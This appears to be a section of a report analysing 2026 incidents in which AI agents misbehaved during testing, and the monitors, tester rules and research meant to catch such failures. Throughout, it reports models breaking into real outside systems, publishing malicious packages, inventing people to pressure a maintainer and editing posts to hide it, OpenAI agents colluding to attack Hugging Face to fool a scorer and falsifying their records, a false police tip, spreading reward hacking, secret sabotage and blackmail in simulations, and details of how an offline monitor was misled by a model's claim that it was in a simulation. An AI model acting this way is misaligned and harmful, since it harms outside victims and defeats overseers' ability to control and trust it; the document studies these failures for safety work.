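These answers address cost well, but the detector still needs records of normal behaviour after every change. LumiMAS originally used more than 2,000 runs per application. Until a company has collected enough new records, it has to tolerate many false alarms or switch the detector off, just when a new tool or model is most likely to cause unfamiliar failures. If the change itself introduced a fault, the detector may also learn from the new records to treat that fault as normal.

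Giving each agent a narrow job would make its normal behaviour easier to learn, in line with Sommer and Paxson's advice on intrusion detection. But several agents with narrow jobs can cause harm together even if each stays within its own limits. In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues knew of no effective method in industry for detecting such failures.

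## Break-ins by Claude models during security tests

Researchers tested most of these detectors on failures they had created themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic found real failures in its records. Its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. The company later replayed the incidents to see which of its monitors would have stopped them, and it wrote new rules for anyone who runs such tests on its unreleased models.

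### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block hacking to find out what the model can do before deciding how to safeguard it. Irregular, a testing company, had built these exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

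- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's system, which it took to be part of the exercise.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. The model downloaded users' data and, in one run, deleted an account.
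- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for another and broke into a real company's system, but stopped once it recognised the company as real.

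Each of these seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by a single agent.

### How Anthropic found them

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

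The search missed the January incident because the AI agents Anthropic had relied on overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found this fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate all four. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

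That result is fairly reassuring because the wider search found every known case again. But Claude did the reviewing, and one of Anthropic's other Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it could not find serious misbehaviour that left no such signs.

The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, whereas a plane crash is impossible to overlook. Anthropic could not write a rule in response to the break-in during that time, and it might not have looked at all if OpenAI had kept quiet.

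### A revised diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). It argued that the models had been wrong about their situation because their instructions were wrong. In September it withdrew this judgement, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

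The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

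Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had permission to attack. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The two models therefore needed different corrections, although both had attacked outsiders.

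In July Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which shows how easily an investigator who sees a single run can mistake luck for good behaviour.

The revised diagnosis affects which rules get written. If the July account had been complete, sealing the test environments would have been enough. Under the September account, training and the monitors also need to change.

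### Unanticipated, but not a new kind

Anthropic's conclusions seem to conflict, because it wrote that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents but also that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment.

Both can be true, because Anthropic had seen the behaviour before but not in this setting. In earlier tests, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that showed signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. The incidents therefore belong to the second grade of novelty, a known behaviour in a new setting.

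There had been milder warnings too. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its environment was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The environment was simulated, so nobody lost money, but the reasoning was much the same as in the later break-in. Anthropic had described biased reasoning before the incidents but had not tracked it closely across training runs.

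Anthropic had also passed up a possible safeguard. While training Mythos 5, it had early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it suspected that they made the model lazy. In its tests, the model behaved only slightly worse without them, and employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards this as a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8.

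The claim that the incidents were not a new kind is probably right, but it tells us less than it seems to, because "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" could describe a great many failures. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is zero if all four incidents belong to one type, and 100% if each is its own type.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting them off did not require predicting how a model would reason, which is a strong argument for access limits. In this case, though, the limit failed because neither company had checked that it was in place.

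### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

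Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was one run in 35. These rates are far higher than the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's search, but they measure something different. Perhaps only a few of the 141,006 runs in that search combined open internet access with a task the model could not solve. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

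In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute has found no resulting harm.

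UK AISI described the behaviour as new. Anthropic's September judgement did not cover this incident, and some of its reasons would not apply here. Anthropic had pointed out that the models in its own four incidents did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done, but agents in the UK tests did both. They were still trying to complete their assigned task, however, and the institute notes that this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". This means people had described the danger before anyone saw it in practice, so it does not belong in the highest grade of novelty.

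The institute had taken precautions that suited earlier models. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary.

General security monitoring raised the alarm after it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down the tests within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. This was a modest success for monitoring that nobody had designed to catch this kind of failure. But an ordinary rule against Tor would have worked just as well, and an agent that did not use Tor might have carried on for longer.

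### What the monitors would have done

Anthropic checked several monitors, including one built after those incidents, against the first three incidents it had disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the newer monitor, which looks for models aggressively probing their test environment, escaping from it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects this, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

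| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitor built afterwards | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Classifiers against hacking | Block it | Block it | Block it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reviews work afterwards | Probably misses it | Catches it | Catches it |

The new monitor has the best result but the weakest test, because Anthropic built it in response to these events and then evaluated it on the same events. The test shows that the monitor works on known cases, which is worth checking, but it is not evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of failure. In the UK tests, for instance, the agents had permission to use the internet, so reaching it would not have been a warning sign. The monitor would have had to recognise that creating false identities was not allowed.

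The classifiers against hacking are older and more general, but their perfect score is also misleading. They normally stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, and they triggered on the instructions for the exercise, before the model had done anything wrong. Even when Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each run, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would protect an ordinary customer's session very well, but they would also block any legitimate hacking test.

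Auto mode, which reviews Claude Code's actions against block rules, is better evidence of how well existing rules work in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic believes auto mode would have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 case, because the model usually gave up the attack after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again, but auto mode usually blocked that too.

Auto mode mostly failed to stop the research model's attack. Anthropic suggests that this was because the run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to interfere with such legitimate work.

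Even a denial rate of 7% might have been enough to make a user step in. If that rate applies to the whole run of about 1,330 actions, auto mode would have denied about 90 of them. In the version that Anthropic described in March, a user had to step in after 20 denials in one session. By then, however, the agent might already have done the damage.

### A monitor that accepted the model's excuse

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. The monitor accepted this description and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

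This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, because hiding them would have exposed the attack. But the offline monitor caught the research model's attack because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The record of its actions alone would probably not have been enough.

A developer could run two monitors, one given the reasoning and one not, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. That would probably have caught everything in these three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, together they would flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they made the same mistakes. Since fewer than one run in 20,000 in Anthropic's first search contained a break-in, nearly all of the alarms would be false.

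### Repeating the exercise in simulation

Seven runs are too few to measure how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic ran simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. An AI auditor simulated the environment, including a realistic internet. Across 150 runs, the researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate set of ordinary programming and data tasks, they counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

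| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 is an outlier. In the hacking exercise, neither newer model did better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement. They are also better evidence of how the models behave in new settings, because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

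The percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often users give agents tasks they cannot complete within their limits. Anthropic has made these scenarios a standard part of its testing before release. The tests should catch a repeat of these failures, but a model that passes could still fail in a situation that nobody has simulated.

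The models believed they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 had given the same excuse on the real internet, where it was false, which counts against the possibility that such a model would behave well whenever real people were at risk.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulations of the UK incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model mentions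 a simulation. This policy seems safer, because a tester who accepts the model's excuse makes the same mistake as the offline monitor.

### The August rules for testers

On 31 August Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic also follows. Some of these practices fix a particular fault in the earlier tests, while others would protect against failures with different causes.

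| Rule | Kind | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions of the environment | Narrow repair | The instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Narrow repair | Models look elsewhere when they cannot reach their target |
| State which targets and actions are allowed | General protection | No instructions had set limits on where to look for the flag |
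| Allow no internet access by default, and check this before each evaluation | General protection | Neither company knew that the internet was reachable |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision | General protection | A sandbox may have flaws that nobody knows about |
| Monitor each run live, and end it if the model exceeds its limits | General protection | Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of runs afterwards |

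All of these rules came after incidents, but the general ones, like the FAA's rule on ground proximity warnings, also cover causes that those incidents did not involve.

The check that a task can be solved would not have prevented two of the four incidents that came before it. Opus 4.6 broke its own target partway through, and the research model's target shut down after 24 hours, so both tasks could have passed a check at the start. Giving models a reliable way to stop might help more. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with clear permission to stop if the environment failed, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

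Stating the limits is a much broader measure, but it works only if the model obeys. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 of its limits before a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start could have much less effect later on. But the researchers added the reminder after the model had committed to its course of action. A clear limit at the start might have kept it from beginning, as Anthropic suggested in July.

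Live monitoring does not depend on the model's cooperation. Testers give the monitor the limits of the exercise, so it works like specification-based detection and can flag kinds of breach that nobody has anticipated. Under the rules, the monitor reads the model's thinking as well as its actions, so it could be misled by the same excuses as the offline monitor. A list of permitted targets should reduce this risk, because any system outside the list is off limits, whether real or simulated.

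Cutting off the internet is the strongest of these protections, but Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need internet access. It then works with the testers to determine whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The UK tests would have needed such an exception. UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default and is adding live monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

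Some failures may matter more for companies that share a supplier than for safety rules. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a nearly identical case at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. One check of Irregular's exercises could have protected both OpenAI and Anthropic.

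### The false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had been inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

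According to Anthropic, the model's instructions forbade it to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. "Destructive" more naturally describes something that deletes or damages than a false tip about a murder, though it could arguably cover both. The case closely resembles the invented example of the overwritten database. The people who wrote the instructions had thought carefully about what could go wrong on a website, but the model still took a harmful action they had not listed.

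The tip cannot be used to judge the August rules, because it came six weeks before them. It also came from an automated exercise in using the web, while the rules deal with hacking tests. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behaviour and describes them all as much less severe than the break-ins. In one, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. This is a minor but real example of the nearest unblocked strategy that Arbital describes.

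Adding "submitting forms" to the list of forbidden actions would be a narrow fix, because a model could still send false information by email or chat. A read-only browser would prevent all three, but it would also stop a model from practising harmless tasks such as filling in a search form.

Anthropic chose a much broader limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company turned off internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It also shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. While internet access is off, Anthropic cannot use those tests to learn how its models behave on the live web.

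## The Hugging Face attack and what researchers had foreseen

Most of the Claude agents that broke into outside systems worked alone, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. An OpenAI spokesperson called this "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, 2026). Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that "None of this was unanticipated". Both can be right, but for safety rules it matters more whether a developer could have acted on the earlier warnings.

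### The attack in outline

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

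Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks, a problem that also came up when Anthropic replayed its own incidents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

OpenAI was slow to realise its role in the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

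In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

### What an investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Cotra later listed five things that had come as a surprise:

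- Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. In fact, about 1,200 agents from separate runs had formed large teams.
- Press reports had mentioned agents "leaving notes" for one another. Cotra thought this might be a garbled account of something minor, such as agents occasionally coming across one another's files, but the agents had several active message boards.
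- Cotra thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. They could already produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it.
- Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and they pressed others to do the same.
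- Agents made great efforts to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent found its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The third surprise shows how a rule written too soon can go wrong. A developer who relied on the early accounts might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the agents' interest in the scorer.

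Cotra's list leaves out whatever Cotra got right, so it is not a fair test of foresight in general. But Cotra was guessing about a past event that the press had partly described, which should be easier than predicting a future one. The investigators' account may also contain mistakes, because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

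### Three earlier predictions

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives unless their designers counteracted them. Even a system with a harmless goal would try to acquire more resources, because they help with almost any goal. It would also try to protect itself. A talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009) gives the example of a machine built to play chess that breaks into other computers, copies itself and steals resources.

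*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot to discuss reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogued what could go wrong when many agents interact. They warned about attacks by swarms of agents and groups that collude and develop dangerous goals or abilities that no single member has. They also pointed out that developers test their systems in isolation.

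| Prediction | What it named | What it left open | A rule someone could have written from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Breaking into other machines and gathering resources | Which systems would do this, and when | Keep agents away from any machine they do not need |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Scoring well by defeating the purpose of the task | How far an agent would go, and whom it would harm | Check how an agent solved a task as well as its score |
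| Hammond and colleagues | Collusion, swarm attacks and group goals | Which agents would collude, and over what | Test agents in groups, and watch for contact between agents that should be separate |

Omohundro's prediction came partly true. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their tasks and collected login details and other access that might help the group. But Omohundro also expected almost all systems to protect their measures of success from corruption. OpenAI's agents tried to corrupt their scorer, and several that volunteered for the group's experiments ended their own runs early. A defender of the theory could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that the agents were protecting the group instead of themselves. That may be true, but a theory that fits either outcome does little to help developers plan.

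Omohundro's argument implies essentially the rule of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had described in 1975. OpenAI already applied this rule to some extent by running its agents in sandboxes. The prediction adds a reason to expect attacks on the sandbox from inside.

Developers acted on the warning about reward hacking. Forlini reports that OpenAI told the public it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. However, patching them one by one is still the incident-driven method, and it did not stop the cheating. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training had reinforced this cheating.

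The recommendation to test agents in groups could probably have helped most. An OpenAI team with experience of such tests might have taken the messages in May more seriously. But 18 months after Hammond and colleagues made the recommendation, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the reports that developers publish with new models. The nuclear industry had also been slow to use forecasts.

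### Scoring predictions in hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe an outcome was predictable once it is known, probably makes the scores above too generous. Hammond and colleagues' overview lists 33 kinds of problem. If each had only a 5% chance of resembling a particular incident by coincidence, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one would seem to fit would be 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82%.

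Choosing forecasts after an attack adds to the bias, because people pick the ones that resemble it and leave out those about things that never happened.

A forecast also does not have to get every detail right to be useful. A developer can decide to keep agents from contacting one another without predicting that they will set up a message board.

A fairer method is to ask people what they expect before they know the result, as researchers did in 2025 with a discovery about how models learn.

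### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the flaws.

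The trained model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable. But it also rated its alignment at only 40, so the researchers began asking it about other things. It answered that AIs should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested poisoning him.

The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

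They then varied the training data. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on insecure code mostly did not when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend less on the flaws themselves than on what hiding them from a user implies about the assistant.

Before publishing, the researchers surveyed colleagues who did not know the results. The respondents rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible findings that included the real ones. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, said in a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans.

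After publication, some people claimed they had expected the result. One of them had at least predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That prediction was correct, but too vague to lead anyone to check a coding model for hostility to humans.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls the survey small and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. The survey is limited evidence, especially without published percentages, but it is much better than people's memories of what they used to think. The evidence that no one had described this kind of failure before is therefore stronger for emergent misalignment than for any of the agent incidents.

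Researchers also found it before anyone knew it had affected a model in real use. Evans reports that some of Anthropic's internal models later turned out to be somewhat misaligned. The company had trained them to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure dangerous abilities, and had not intended to change their values.

A rule against training on insecure code would have been far too narrow. Researchers at Imperial College London also got misaligned answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical or financial advice. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries a broader approach, using a language model to score training data for features that earlier experiments linked to misalignment, such as whether the bad behaviour looks intentional. A developer could use these scores as a warning before training.

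Testing the finished model may not be enough, because a model can misbehave only on topics that few testers would think to ask about. In one experiment that Evans describes, researchers trained a model on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes were poisonous. The model behaved normally until a question involved the sea. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo.

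### Simulated workplaces

Truthful AI found its result by accident, but other researchers look for failures deliberately. Formal hazard analysis can be done on paper, while Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested real models in invented workplaces for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They devised scenarios in which a failure would do harm, had an AI auditor act them out with models from six companies, and read the transcripts. They found four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling records to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

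In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on an AI project that it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, then reported success. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and kept it secret in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models all interfered in some runs, but never secretly.

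With only 20 runs per model, the measured rates are imprecise. By the Wilson method, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario on only some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a clean record for one of the others may mean only that they did not find the situation that would provoke sabotage. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

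In one run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company's founder mislead investors and removed a suspicious payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it discovered the fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A rule against helping with fraud would cover the first run, but it would not settle how far an agent may go to expose fraud.

These were all simulations, and it is too early to tell whether the same failures will occur in real use. But an earlier set of simulations, run by Anthropic in 2025, did reveal a kind of failure that later occurred outside the lab. In those simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Later, a real agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The threats differed, but in both cases an agent tried to coerce a person who stood in its way. Anthropic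 already had a test for such behaviour when the real attack happened, and it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios.

### Cheating that spreads

Tests of one agent at a time can miss a failure that spreads from agent to agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the plans for the experiments before collecting the results (preregistration), which gives some protection against hindsight bias.

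The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The only way to pass that test was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An agent that obeyed them could either hand in correct code and fail the test, or point out the fault. In most experiments the agents could see a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied what the record contained.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
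|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on detection, because the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Even a rejected cheat gives other agents a method to copy, so a developer could also remove rejected work from the shared record.

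Some agents cheated without having seen an example. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record that were not given it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

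The cheating did not always spread. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often such a chain would start on its own in other work.

Vaid's study came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents had already adopted goals from one another. Google DeepMind had also seen something similar. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a group of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the cheat spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid's study did not foresee the problem, but its experiments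 can separate causes that occur together in an incident, such as seeing a cheat and seeing that someone accepted it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also announced changes to its sandboxes, monitoring, training and response to warnings.

OpenAI is isolating its agents' environments more fully and adding controls so that breaking into one service does not give access to the internet or the rest of its network. The old sandbox also limited access, and it failed, so OpenAI now plans to have its models continuously test the new barriers with simulated attacks.

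OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not used them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it knew about the attack, so the estimate has the same weakness as Anthropic's test of its new monitor. Agents that try to falsify their records may also become better at hiding their reasoning.

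For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes could be too long, since DeepMind's agents spread a cheat in 27. OpenAI wants to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It rewards them for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and is developing exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

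Teaching AI agents to distrust other agents has its own risks. Anderson describes how Claude, after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents, lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business exercises, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed them.

Finally, OpenAI is writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run. These rules directly respond to the signs that no one acted on in May. They may also be the change that helps most with other failures, because staff can stop a worrying run before anyone has worked out what kind of failure it is. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

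## Capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

OpenAI made those changes after an attack, but it also has a policy meant to apply before anything goes wrong, as do Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each policy sets capability thresholds, so the developer has to name dangerous abilities in advance and test its models for them. If this works, it can prevent the first disaster of a given kind, which a rule written afterwards cannot do.

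### How a threshold works

One such danger is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic maintains protections that include classifiers to block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.

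Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so without waiting for proof or an attack, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level.

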